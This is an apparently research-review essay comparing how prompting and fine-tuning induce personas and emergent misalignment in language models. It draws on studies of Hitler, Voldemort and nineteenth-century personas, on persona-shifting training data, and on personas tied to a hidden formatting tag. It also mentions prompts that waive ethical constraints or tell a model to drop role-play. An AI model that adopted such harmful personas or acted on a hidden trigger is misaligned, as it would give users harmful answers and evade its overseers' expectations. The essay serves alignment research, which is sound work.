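In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from similar prompts and can be explained without an evil persona. They ran the training prompts through each model before fine-tuning and averaged the activations. They then measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts that had been closer to the training data received more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

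If training only added a constant to the odds of malice, distance from the training data should matter little. So the result is evidence against the simplest version of the joint equation, but it does not rule out a persona whose odds depend on the subject. For example, the insecure training examples might affect the odds more when the question is about code than when it is about cooking, just as a question in a prompt is part of the context.

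Li and colleagues also compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which were given either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers.

| Method | Average correlation of distance with harm | Range over four models | Average harm score, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 | 27.7 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 | 49.9 |
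| Eight evil answers in the prompt | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 | 17.5 |

They conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a persona that a prompt induces. The comparison does not establish this, because the distances are measured from the insecure-code training data, and the prompts contained no insecure code. There is little reason to expect a prompted model to become more harmful near that data. A fairer test would put the insecure code in the prompt, or fine-tune on the eight evil answers and measure distances from those.

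Li and colleagues also found that the format of the data matters. Rewriting bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice, reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. A persona account can partly explain this, because a function that returns the sentence "I have a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos" is weaker evidence about the speaker's tastes than a direct answer. As with the aesthetic preferences, the explanation would be more convincing if someone measured the likelihoods first.

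A more serious difficulty comes from training data that give no evidence of bad character. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on appropriate advice, such as recommending that researchers keep and share their data. The models then recommended keeping and sharing app users' private data. The rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% before training to 11.9–31.2% after it. Training on advice about selecting farm animals by sex had a larger effect, raising the rate on gender equality questions to 29.2–51.1%. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no model exceeded 2%.

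A considerate adviser would tell researchers to keep their data and would also protect app users, so persona selection gives no obvious reason to expect this result. Proposing a character who recommends keeping data in every situation would only redescribe the behaviour. The model seems instead to have learned a response and applied it to questions that resembled the training questions. Persona selection may still explain the effects of training on insecure code, but not every broad effect of fine-tuning is an inference about character.

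The same experiments provide an early test of cancellation. Adding 50 appropriate answers about privacy to the 1,000 training examples brought misalignment on privacy questions back to its original rate. Bakman and colleagues also left the training unchanged and put 2 to 32 appropriate examples in the prompt, which nearly eliminated the misalignment on all three subjects they studied, except for Llama-3-8B on gender equality. Contrary evidence in either the training data or the prompt can therefore reverse the effect, as the joint equation predicts.

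The results on which examples reduce misalignment are less favourable to a shared persona. Mixing in even 4,000 examples of generally safe behaviour did not reliably reduce the misalignment on privacy, although 50 examples on the right subject did. If the training had made the model's general character worse, thousands of examples of good character should have helped. The model seems instead to have needed examples of how to answer this kind of question, and a few in the prompt were enough.

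## The same biographical facts given in a prompt and in training

Biographical facts allow one of the closest comparisons of how in-context learning and fine-tuning affect a model's persona. Researchers gave one model the same facts in a prompt and through fine-tuning, then used a prompt to counteract the training. For famous people, the results fit fairly well with the idea that the model makes the same inference about who is speaking in both cases. Other harmless data, such as old names for birds, change a model's persona through fine-tuning but have almost no effect in a prompt, which is harder to explain by a shared inference.

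### Harmless facts as training data

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues followed their work on emergent misalignment with a study of training data that contain nothing harmful. Training on a narrow set of examples changed a model's behaviour broadly, in ways the examples didn't specify, an effect they called weird generalisation. One data set consists of harmless facts about Hitler's life. A model trained on it can adopt his persona on unrelated subjects and answer questions about ethics or daily life differently, sometimes harmfully.

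Some of the other data sets contain no biography. The model that spoke as if the United States had 38 states was trained on archaic bird names. Another set trains a model to use German place names, such as Danzig for what is now Gdańsk, Poland, when asked to name a place. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a model trained on these answers starts to express German nationalism and bring up the history of the imperial and Nazi eras unprompted, although the data include no nationalist text. Another set is about Israeli dishes.

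Persona selection explains the birds and the cities as it explains the biography. A German of the early twentieth century is more likely than an ordinary assistant to write "Danzig", so each answer that uses the name makes such a speaker more likely. But neither this speaker nor the one who uses old bird names has a name or birthplace. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines a nineteenth-century persona purely by its behaviour, which is to treat that century as the present. The 81 test questions range from what year it is to whether the model is an AI.

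### The same facts in a prompt

For *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi and colleagues put a growing number of the Hitler facts into a prompt and asked ten questions 20 times each, always in a separate conversation. Five questions were about details such as a name and a birthplace, and a second model judged whether the answers were Hitler's. The other five came from tests for emergent misalignment, and the second model scored those answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. Each point on a curve therefore comes from 100 answers, 20 to each of five questions.

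Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler in half of its answers with about six facts in its prompt, and in nearly all with 15. The belief dynamics equation of Bigelow and colleagues fits this curve well. Alignment fell at the same time, but the post gives two different figures for how far. Its summary and a later comparison report a drop in the score from about 92 to about 53, while the main account of the result reports a score of 20 to 30 with 32 facts. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since it is at most about ten points either way for an average of 100 scores. The two figures may refer to different prompt lengths, but the post doesn't specify this. The safest reading is that alignment fell by roughly 40 to 70 points.

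The change was also narrower than those five questions suggest. On a set of 38 questions that also covered daily life, science and ethics, and AI and society, the score fell only from about 91 to 74. On the emergent misalignment questions within that set, it fell to about 68. Many of the other questions, especially those about AI and society, got similar answers with or without the persona.

The effect on GPT-4.1 was milder. Its identification with Hitler levelled off at around 90%, and its alignment dropped only to between 70 and 80. If its normal score is about 92, like Llama's, and one answer in ten came from the ordinary assistant, the answers in character would have averaged about 73. GPT-4.1 therefore took on the name much more readily than the views, and a single number for the strength of the persona can't describe both models. The 90% ceiling is a smaller problem. The belief dynamics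 equation has no ceiling, because the evidence keeps growing, but Arora and colleagues' formula allows one if the persona itself gives the expected answer only nine times in ten.

Long prompts might degrade a model's answers whatever they contain, so the experiment needs harmless personas as a control. A later paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec included them, testing nine personas on thirteen models. Models fully adopted the harmless personas and showed almost no misalignment, while models given harmful personas expressed those figures' characteristic views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%. This is good evidence that the misalignment comes from who the facts describe.

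The 3 to 10 facts needed to pass 50% in those experiments seem to be enough only for well-known figures. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B with ten historical people and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Average identification was 10% at six facts, 25% at ten and 50% at 32. The model adopted the more famous characters in 80–100% of its answers and some obscure ones in none, so a 50% average like this one depends more on how many of the personas a prompt can induce than on how many facts it takes to induce them.

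Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on each persona and got 98% identification. This figure isn't comparable to the 50% from prompts, because the training data were 300 answers written in character, some of which named the persona, and the test kept a system prompt that described it.

*InterviewSim* (2026) comes closer to a matched comparison, using interview answers from people of varying fame. With 100 answers in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 74.8% for similarity to the person's personality and contradicted the facts 13.8% of the time. LoRA training on about 1,375 answers per person raised similarity to 77.8% and contradictions to 16.6%. The two methods therefore conveyed personality about equally well, although training used nearly fourteen times as many answers.

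Models also differ in which personas they adopt easily. Berczi and colleagues prompted models with data about the Terminator, a film character who is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. GPT-4.1 gave evil answers to questions set in 1984 about 44% of the time after a single example, and 70–79% of the time with more. Llama, which had adopted the Hitler persona more quickly than GPT-4.1, reached only about 30% after 32 examples. If fine-tuning starts from the same priors as prompting, GPT-4.1 should need less training than Llama to adopt the Terminator persona and more to adopt the Hitler persona. Training both models on both data sets would be a simple test of this.

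### Contrary facts after training

Berczi and colleagues tested whether evidence in a prompt can cancel evidence from training by filling the prompt of their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with contrary facts. In one example, an assistant explains that it has no body and so doesn't wear glasses. After two epochs of training, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the prompt reversed 68% of the fall in alignment. After five epochs, the model identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the prompt reversed 14% of the fall.

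The joint model, in which training and prompts add to the same log-odds, predicts this direction, and a rough calculation can test whether it also predicts the amounts. Suppose that the loss of alignment is proportional to the probability of the persona. A recovery of 68% then means that the contrary facts lowered this probability from 71% to about 23%, which reduces the log-odds by 2.1. After five epochs the log-odds start at 4.6, so the same facts should reduce them to 2.5. The probability would fall only from 99% to 92%, a recovery of 7%.

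The observed 14% is twice that, but a measured rate of 99% gives a very imprecise estimate of the starting log-odds. With 100 answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 94.5% to 99.8%, and the predicted recovery then ranges from 29% down to 1%. The result is therefore compatible with a sum of log-odds, but it isn't strong evidence for one, since almost any account of training predicts that a persona becomes harder to undo the longer a model trains on it. A better test would try several amounts of contrary evidence at each of several checkpoints with rates between 20% and 80%, where 100 answers give a far more precise estimate of the log-odds.

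In the models trained for one and two epochs, the first four to eight contrary facts made identification with Hitler more frequent, which doesn't fit the simple sum. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a series of short personal questions and answers resembled the fine-tuning data, which brought out the persona until the content of the answers outweighed the resemblance. If so, training not only raised the prior but also made the question-and-answer format evidence for the Hitler persona, which it would hardly have been in the original model. The joint equation would then need a context term that changes with training, so researchers couldn't measure that term on the original model and reuse it for the fine-tuned one.

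### A persona tied to a tag

Berczi and colleagues also showed that a prompt alone could tie the persona to a formatting tag. The prompt mixed tagged facts about Hitler with an equal number of untagged answers from a normal assistant. Llama then answered tagged questions as Hitler almost every time and stayed closer to the assistant on untagged ones. Putting the tags on the assistant's answers instead reversed the pattern, so the tag itself separated the two personas.

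The training version of the experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 90 facts with tags, together with ordinary answers that the model had generated itself. The fine-tuned model identified as Hitler in 60% of its answers when the tag was present. Adding contrary facts to the prompt reduced this to 0% when those facts came with the tag, but raised it to 72% when they came without it.

They interpret this as two separate posteriors, one for tagged text and one for untagged text. That explains why tagged evidence was so much more effective, but it doesn't explain the rise. If the posteriors are separate, untagged evidence should not change the tagged one, as the post says. The post also says that untagged evidence strengthens the tagged persona in relative terms, but that is a different claim and requires some connection between the two posteriors.

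A Bayesian model that takes the fine-tuned model's probabilities as its prior predicts that untagged assistant answers in the prompt will lower the chance of a Hitler answer to a tagged question. If the prior is 50% for "Hitler when there is a tag, the assistant otherwise", 40% for "always the assistant" and 10% for "always Hitler", that chance starts at 60%. The untagged answers rule out "always Hitler" and fit the other two possibilities equally well, so these rescale to 56% and 44%, and the chance of a Hitler answer falls to 56%. It would rise only if the untagged answers were more likely under the tag rule than under "always the assistant". That might happen if a prompt full of them resembled the model's fine-tuning data, which would be the same kind of format effect as in the untagged model.

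The rise may be due to chance. If both rates come from 100 answers, as in the rest of the study, the 12-point difference has a standard error of 6.6 points and a 95% interval from about −1 to +25. The answers also come from only five questions, so it is even less certain how the model would respond to other questions. The data are consistent with no change, which is what we would expect if the posteriors were separate. The drop from 60% to 0%, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

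There is therefore only weak support for the reported danger that contrary evidence without the tag can reinforce a hidden persona. The result does support the more modest warning that a prompt can fail to affect a persona that training has tied to another context.

### Data that change the persona only in training

Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 examples from the data on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names into a prompt and saw essentially no change of persona, a result their post reports briefly. Training on the same kind of data has a clear effect, at least for the cities and the birds. This is the biggest difference between prompting and training in the post.

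Their explanation is that a prompt needs to point to a coherent persona that is well represented in the pretraining data, and a list of birds or cities doesn't. This fits the successes quite well. Prompts worked to some degree for Hitler, the Terminator and three US presidents, and for Sturgeon and colleagues' most famous characters. But it doesn't explain why prompting and fine-tuning give different results. If the model has no nineteenth-century persona, training on bird names can't select one either, yet the trained model talks about the nineteenth century as the present. The explanation would hold only if training constructs the persona, or if old usage spreads to related topics without any inference about a speaker, much as Li and colleagues argue for emergent misalignment. In either case, fine-tuning would not be performing the same inference as prompting.

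The prompts might also contain too little evidence. An old bird name is a weaker clue to the speaker's identity than a fact about his birthplace, and training can go over its examples several times. In the earlier illustration, the persona started at log-odds of −6 and N examples added 2√N. If N bird names add only 0.3√N, then 90 of them bring the persona to a probability of 4%, which a small test could easily miss, and it takes 400 to reach 50%. Many current models can read prompts with 400 examples, so this explanation is easy to check. Researchers should also train a model on the same 90 examples, because training on a larger set would not be a fair comparison.

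Another possibility is that the model can explain the examples in a prompt, but not those in training, by assuming that the user wants a pattern continued. After a dozen questions about birds with old-fashioned answers, the model can naturally conclude that this conversation calls for old-fashioned bird names. This explains the examples at least as well as assuming that the speaker is from the nineteenth century, and it implies nothing about the number of states or the current year. In training, the model usually sees each question by itself, with no earlier answers to set a pattern, so the explanation for the old name has to be something the model brings to every conversation, such as who is speaking.

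A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. The model starts with the same three explanations whether the facts are given in a prompt or in training. If the explanation is "continuing a pattern", the chance of an old name depends on whether earlier answers have set the pattern.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of an old name | After ten examples in a prompt | After ten separate training examples |
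|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 89.9% | 1% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Nineteenth-century speaker | 0.1% | 50% | 0.3% | almost 100% |
| Assistant continuing a pattern | 10% | 1% for the first answer, then 90% | 99.7% | about 0% |

In the prompt, the speaker's probability reaches 20% after two examples and then declines, because each additional old name fits the pattern better than it fits the speaker. If the prompts were merely too short, more examples should raise the probability, so a run with several hundred bird names could distinguish the two explanations.

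The same idea can explain the cases where prompts work. When the examples are facts about one man's life, continuing the pattern means answering as that man, which does determine how to answer questions about power or gender. This is consistent with Berczi and colleagues' remark that the models recognise the user's intent and play the role. The idea also fits the results with gated prompts, since a model that continues whichever pattern matches the question's format would give Hitler's answers after a tag and the assistant's without one.

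Experiments with harmful examples give direct evidence that such a reading of the prompt matters. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, showed that narrow bad examples in a prompt can make models from four families misaligned on unrelated questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, then kept the bad answers the same and changed only their presentation. They showed a Gemini model eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, either as answers an assistant had given or as documents to consult. The advice raised the rate of misalignment on a broad set of questions by about 30 percentage points when presented as an assistant's answers, but had almost no effect when presented as documents. Asking the model to continue in the same style raised the rate for financial documents from 0% to 68%,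 while the same request with safe documents had no effect.

So for this model, whether the examples had any influence beyond their own text depended on what the user seemed to want. This supports the bird-name argument only indirectly. The argument needs a pattern so narrow that it prevents behaviour from spreading, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments, continuing the pattern caused behaviour to spread, presumably because a model can be reckless about almost anything. Grok also showed the effect, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not.

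If the pattern explanation is right, a single model could still describe both routes, but it would have to be more complicated than the joint equation, which treats an example as the same evidence wherever it appears. In the table, both routes use the same hypotheses, the same prior and Bayes' rule, but they lead to opposite conclusions because ten examples in a row and ten separate examples are different observations. No constant factor could convert one into the other. Someone who holds that both routes perform the same inference could accept this without contradiction, but would have to specify in advance which patterns a model can recognise in a prompt and how far each one extends.

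The pattern explanation can also be tested in training, which should keep it from being used to explain away every failed prompt. Suppose researchers pack ten bird questions into each training text and compute the loss only on the last few answers. The earlier answers already make the old names likely, so training does less to push the model toward a nineteenth-century persona. Inoculation prompting works for much the same reason. Training on the same questions one at a time should produce a stronger persona. If both versions produced an equally strong one, that would be evidence against the pattern explanation.

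Screening training data by putting samples in a prompt takes less compute than training on them, but in either case the bird names suggest that it can miss what the data would do to a model. Ninety examples in a prompt produced almost no sign of the persona that appears after training.

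## How deeply a persona is held after prompting and after fine-tuning

When a model answers "I am Lord Voldemort", Voldemort may have replaced the assistant as its default character, or the model may still be speaking as the assistant, who is playing Voldemort because the user seems to want it. According to the role-play objection, examples in a prompt produce an assistant playing a part, while fine-tuning produces a new default character. If so, prompting and fine-tuning lead to different conclusions about who is speaking, even when both models give the same name. Experiments support the distinction between playing a part and having a new default character, but some prompts instill a persona more deeply than some training runs do.

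### The objection and the reply

A reader who tried to replicate the experiment in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* suspected that Llama was following an implicit instruction rather than selecting a persona. Berczi and colleagues largely agreed but still count such role-play as persona selection, because many models take on the character's typical behaviour by either route. The only difference may be whether the model is "aware" that it is playing someone. They added that in their early experiments, fine-tuning "realized" personas more fully than prompting did.

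This reply qualifies the post's conclusion that both routes seem to act on the same underlying belief state. The word "realized" comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes his claim that Claude realizes the assistant rather than role-playing it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic responded by asking what the model is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. It seems odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy, and if it realizes only its conception of Kennedy, that sounds a lot like role-play.

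"Role-play" has a broad and a narrow meaning. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed the term for the behaviour of dialogue agents in general, to describe it without attributing human characteristics to the model. A fine-tuned persona is also role-play in that sense, so calling it role-play is no objection. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for an assistant that plays someone else. If the assistant is role-playing in this narrow sense, its refusals, its description of itself as a language model and its knowledge of modern facts should return when a question gives it a reason to drop the act.

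### Four versions of Voldemort

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how deeply a model holds an induced persona. The model responds to 30 items, and GPT-4.1 judges the answers. Two scores from 0 to 1 summarise the results. Persona-adoption depth combines five measures of identity, such as how often the model names itself as the character, how rarely it admits to playing a role, and whether it keeps the identity when asked to drop the character and speak as a language model. Value drift combines six measures, most of which track refusals of harmful requests and answers to moral questions.

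They made GPT-4.1 into Voldemort in four ways and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the same answers as a check.

| Method | Depth | Depth, second judge | Value drift | Value drift, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning tied to a tag, tag present | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

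All four versions introduce themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made from examples gives the assistant's standard refusal, as the role-play objection predicts, and the other three offer advice. But the tagged fine-tune has the same low value drift as the version made from examples, and the system prompt scores higher than plain fine-tuning on both measures. With Stalin as the persona, the system prompt again matched or exceeded plain fine-tuning on every measure of identity, although fine-tuning scored higher on a few measures of value drift.

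The system prompt's score of 0.99 is hard to interpret, because the prompt includes an instruction to answer all later questions in character. A model that was only following that instruction would also stay in character when a user asked it to stop. Berczi and colleagues tried several wordings, and those that kept an instruction to stay in character gave depths of 0.91 to 0.99 and value drifts of 0.56 to 0.66. The bare sentence "You are Lord Voldemort" gave a depth of 0.85 but a value drift of only 0.18. Most of the change in values therefore came from the instruction to act, which the 32 examples did not include. Adding it after the examples would make the comparison between the two kinds of prompt fairer.

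Two personas that the researchers did not design also changed a model's identity without a matching change in its values. Thor first appeared in models that the UK AI Security Institute had made emergently misaligned. When Berczi and colleagues gave one of these models a system prompt that waived ethical constraints, it called itself Thor in all eight samples. But it refused all 40 harmful requests and often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, which gave it a depth of 0.51. Spiral, a mystical voice that a short seed text brings out in GPT-4o, reached a depth of 0.81 and also refused all 40 requests.

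No configuration combined low depth with high value drift, which Berczi and colleagues describe as no behaviour change without identity adoption. That may only reflect what they tested, since every configuration had a named character to identify with. A model that gave harmful answers without taking any name would have no identity score. The value-drift score also measures only movement towards harm, so a model that had fully absorbed the values of Marie Curie, their harmless control, would score close to zero.

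The same system prompt affected models very differently, giving Voldemort a depth of 0.96 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.35 in Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude rarely refused the identity questions, but mostly answered them as an assistant. It identified as Voldemort at a rate of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's character training is responsible. In the joint equation, this would mean Claude starts from lower log-odds for any persona other than its own. The gap between 0.43 and 0.95 corresponds to 3.2 units of log-odds. Claude should then also need more fine-tuning to become Voldemort, but Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-4.1.

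Berczi and colleagues call the work unfinished, and their scores are less precise than the two decimal places imply. Most configurations had eight samples per question, and a true rate from about 20% to 80% could easily produce four out of eight. The four Voldemorts had 32 samples per question, but the error estimates do not cover differences between training runs. The wording of the questions also had large effects. When the researchers replaced a leading question about whether the tagged model saw the assistant as a subordinate, the score fell from 0.80 to 0. Rewording also lowered the rate at which Voldemort explained away his knowledge of modern subjects, from 0.94 to 0.55. The published scores use the more open wordings, but another reasonable choice of questions could change them again.

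### Whether the model represents the persona's beliefs as true

What a model says about itself may not reveal whether it is acting, so Sturgeon and colleagues looked at its activations. They used a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the products. They chose the weights so that the total would be high for 800 true statements and low for 800 false ones, then applied the formula to new statements. To compare models, they rescaled the raw total s:

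calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

F is the average total for false statements and T is the average for true ones, so a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1.

Each of 15 historical personas has 120 false claims that the person would have believed and another 120, on similar topics, that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a luminiferous aether but rejected that the Sun orbits the Earth. If a model is merely playing Darwin, the aether claim should still score as false.

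Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in character raised the probe's score for the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. The score is below the midpoint but well above 0 because the probe rated these falsehoods as fairly plausible even before fine-tuning. Prompting did not make the beliefs score as true either. With 32 biographical facts in the prompt, the raw totals fell for every type of statement, by 0.50 for the persona's false beliefs and by 1.38 for falsehoods the person would have rejected. The prompt therefore favoured the persona's beliefs by 0.88 in relative terms. But facts about other people from the set produced a gap of 0.67, so most of the effect on Llama does not depend on who the facts describe.

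The result was different for emergently misaligned models, which Sturgeon and colleagues had trained on bad medical advice. On Llama, scores rose by 0.28 for false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities, the two categories that changed most. The average change across all 13 categories, including harmless controls, was about 0.11.

They also tested how the models behaved under pressure by writing a false claim as if the model had said it, then replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

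| Training | Defended the claim, Llama 3.3 70B | Defended the claim, Qwen3 8B | Reasoned from the claim, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14% | 17% | 35% |
| Open character training | 62% | 42% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 43% | 82% |

Personas induced only by a prompt defended their claims less often than the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned Darwin retracted his claim about the aether while staying in character, saying that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The persona's modesty could explain this, since the description used to write Darwin's training answers called him modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty. But a modest Darwin who believed in the aether should give up his true beliefs just as readily. Across the 15 personas, the fine-tuned models defended true beliefs of the period 65% of the time and false ones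 14%, so modern knowledge still affected which beliefs they defended.

The results for the misaligned models are harder to interpret. These models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including plain errors of geography that the probe still scored as false. On Llama they also defended falsehoods more often than truths, 56% against 35%. Believing the falsehoods would not explain why they abandoned truths so often. Training on bad advice may instead have taught them a habit of giving wrong answers, which would include both defending falsehoods and retracting truths. The higher probe scores for claims about atrocities suggest that training did more than teach this habit in that area.

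Costa and Vicente offer another explanation in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, that this training damages a model's general ability to simulate characters. They had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing various personas. Training on insecure code reduced the models' consistency within a persona by 65% on average and pushed the variation between personas beyond the range seen in 13 other models. Without a persona, the misaligned models gave answers near the top of the scale, unlike original models playing toxic characters. If this explanation is right, a misaligned model has partly lost the ability to keep characters apart, and doesn't hold a villain's beliefs more deeply than a model playing one.

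### Where the line falls

In both studies, how deeply a model holds a persona does not depend only on whether the persona was trained. Persona fine-tuning resembles prompting on the truth probe, while open character training and emergent misalignment have a deeper effect. The amount of training does not explain the difference. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained character models and misaligned models on equal numbers of examples, the character models defended their claims 2–10% of the time and the misaligned models 33–49%.

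The training context may be a better explanation. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their persona models with a system prompt that described the character, and tested them with the same prompt. As with inoculation prompting, when the prompt already explains the answers, the model has less to learn in its weights. Bad medical advice comes with no such description, so training on it has to change the model's default persona.

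In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the further a system prompt moved a model's average activations from those of the default assistant, the more a behaviour trained under that prompt stayed confined to it. They measured these shifts before training, then trained 120 models, covering four behaviours (such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user) under 15 system prompts. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

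They also changed the distance between a prompt and the default assistant. Flattery that a model learned under a "playful" prompt was normally 26 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others. When they first trained the model to answer the playful prompt as the default assistant would, the difference fell to 6 points. When they instead trained it to answer the playful prompt as it would answer other unusual prompts, the difference was 11 to 14 points. A description of Darwin in 1882 is presumably far from the default assistant, so what a model learns under it should not spread to other prompts. Fine-tuning on the same 300 answers without the description would test this, and so would training on bad medical advice with a system prompt that describes a reckless doctor.

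Prompts can also have deeper effects than the biographical facts did. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a similar probe for factual answers on Gemma 3 27B. They included examples in which the model had been told to answer everything with the opposite, so that the probe wouldn't simply track which answers the model was willing to give. They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which an AI talks about its own consciousness. By the end, the probe scored the claim to have subjective experience as more factual than the denial. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. A story on a related theme had a much weaker effect when the text presented it as fiction.

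This is an exception to the claim that prompting leaves a model's representation of truth alone, though the two experiments tested different things. The conversation covered the claims that the probe later scored, while Darwin's biographical facts need not mention the aether. The weak effect of fiction fits the role-play objection, since a model has less reason to revise what it treats as true when a text is openly a performance. Lampinen and colleagues warn from their results that what a probe measures may change with the context, a concern that applies to all such studies. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model takes it as true.

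### Pressure to break character

The best evidence that training makes a persona firmer comes from Maiya and colleagues. Their method, open character training, starts from about ten first-person statements describing a character, such as a sarcastic or loving assistant. They have a larger model answer questions in character, and train a smaller model to favor those answers over its own. They then train the smaller model on 12,000 texts it generated by describing itself or talking with a copy of itself.

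They applied this to three open models and 11 personas, then added instructions meant to break the character. One instruction was to ignore any notions of role-play and respond in a way true to the model's "real identity". They then used a separate classifier to identify the persona from the answer. Prompted models often reverted to the generic assistant. Activation steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and the trained personas were the most recognisable on average.

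In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. Classification scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Models trained without the 12,000 self-written texts scored 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, because they more often returned to the original model's manner after its first answer. How well a trained persona resists evidence in the prompt therefore depends partly on the kind of training.

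*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* points the same way for beliefs.

In that 2026 paper, researchers trained a model to treat any fact listed in a tagged part of its system prompt as true. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained model's beliefs did not withstand pushback over several turns. Beliefs held up better in models that were each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

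A reader of *Personascope* cited Maiya and colleagues' results as a reason to doubt that a short system prompt can match fine-tuning. The findings are compatible if the studies compared different things. Maiya and colleagues used models with at most eight billion weights, and the reader wondered whether larger models follow system prompts better. Open character training is also much more thorough than plain fine-tuning. And a model told to return to its real identity can easily go from sarcasm back to the ordinary assistant, while *Personascope*'s prompt had told the model to answer everything as Voldemort. Running both kinds of training and both kinds of prompt on one large model would show which of these differences matters.

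### A difference in kind or in amount

If the depth of a persona is just the amount of evidence for it, a prompted persona is a weaker version of a trained one, and more evidence in the prompt would close the gap. Some results fit this account well. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, raising its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt demanding refusal lowered the fine-tuned model's rate to 26%, while a malicious prompt raised the original model's rate to 76%. They interpret this as a sign that a default persona persists beneath the prompt. Adding training evidence and context evidence together would produce the same pattern, although rates of 0% and 100% are too extreme to test whether the amounts add up.

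Sturgeon and colleagues' data also suggest that examples and system prompts differ mainly in degree. Their judge rated how strongly answers to open questions expressed the character's outlook, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 59 with a system prompt, which always induced the identity, and 5 with no prompt. With 32 facts, the model took on the identity in 50% of its answers. If the facts produced the system prompt's persona half the time, the average rating should be about 32, midway between 59 and 5, and it was 30. With 15 facts, the same calculation gives 25, and the rating was 25.5. The calculation is less accurate with ten facts, giving 19 when the rating was 13.

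The fine-tuning results do not fit this mixture. The fine-tuned models took on the identity about as often as the model with the system prompt, but their answers scored 87. Part of the increase may come from style, because the models were trained on answers written in character and the judge gave such answers higher scores.

The Voldemort scores are a stronger reason to doubt that a single amount of evidence for the persona determines both depth and value drift. Prompted only with "You are Lord Voldemort", GPT-4.1 had a depth of 0.85 and a value drift of 0.18. After plain fine-tuning, its depth was 0.72 and its value drift was 0.41. If one amount determined both scores, the prompted model, which had the higher depth, should also have had the higher value drift. The reversal could disappear with another training run or other questions, but the difference in value drift is large.

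A model could assign separate probabilities to "the user wants Voldemort's voice" and "the speaker has Voldemort's values", so evidence can favour the first without raising the second much. Prompts and training can supply evidence for either hypothesis, which would explain why neither method always produces the more deeply held persona. To test this, researchers could stop fine-tuning when a model identifies as Darwin in half of its answers, then choose a prompt that has the same effect on the original model. If the fine-tuned model still defends the aether more often than the prompted one when speaking as Darwin, the methods differ in more than the amount of evidence they supply for the persona.

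## Facts a model can use from a prompt but not after training

Judging how deeply a model holds a persona takes many questions and much interpretation. Testing whether it can use a new fact is easier, because a question about an invented person has one right answer. Some of the largest gaps between in-context learning and fine-tuning have also appeared on such questions. A model can usually draw simple conclusions from a new fact in its prompt, but after training on the same fact, it may be able to do little more than complete sentences like those in its training data.

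One explanation is that in-context learning and fine-tuning infer different things from the same evidence. Another is that the model learns the fact either way, but training stores it in a form that the model can retrieve in only one direction. The first explanation would be strong evidence against the idea that both methods perform the same inference about personas, while the second might have little bearing on it.

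### The reversal curse

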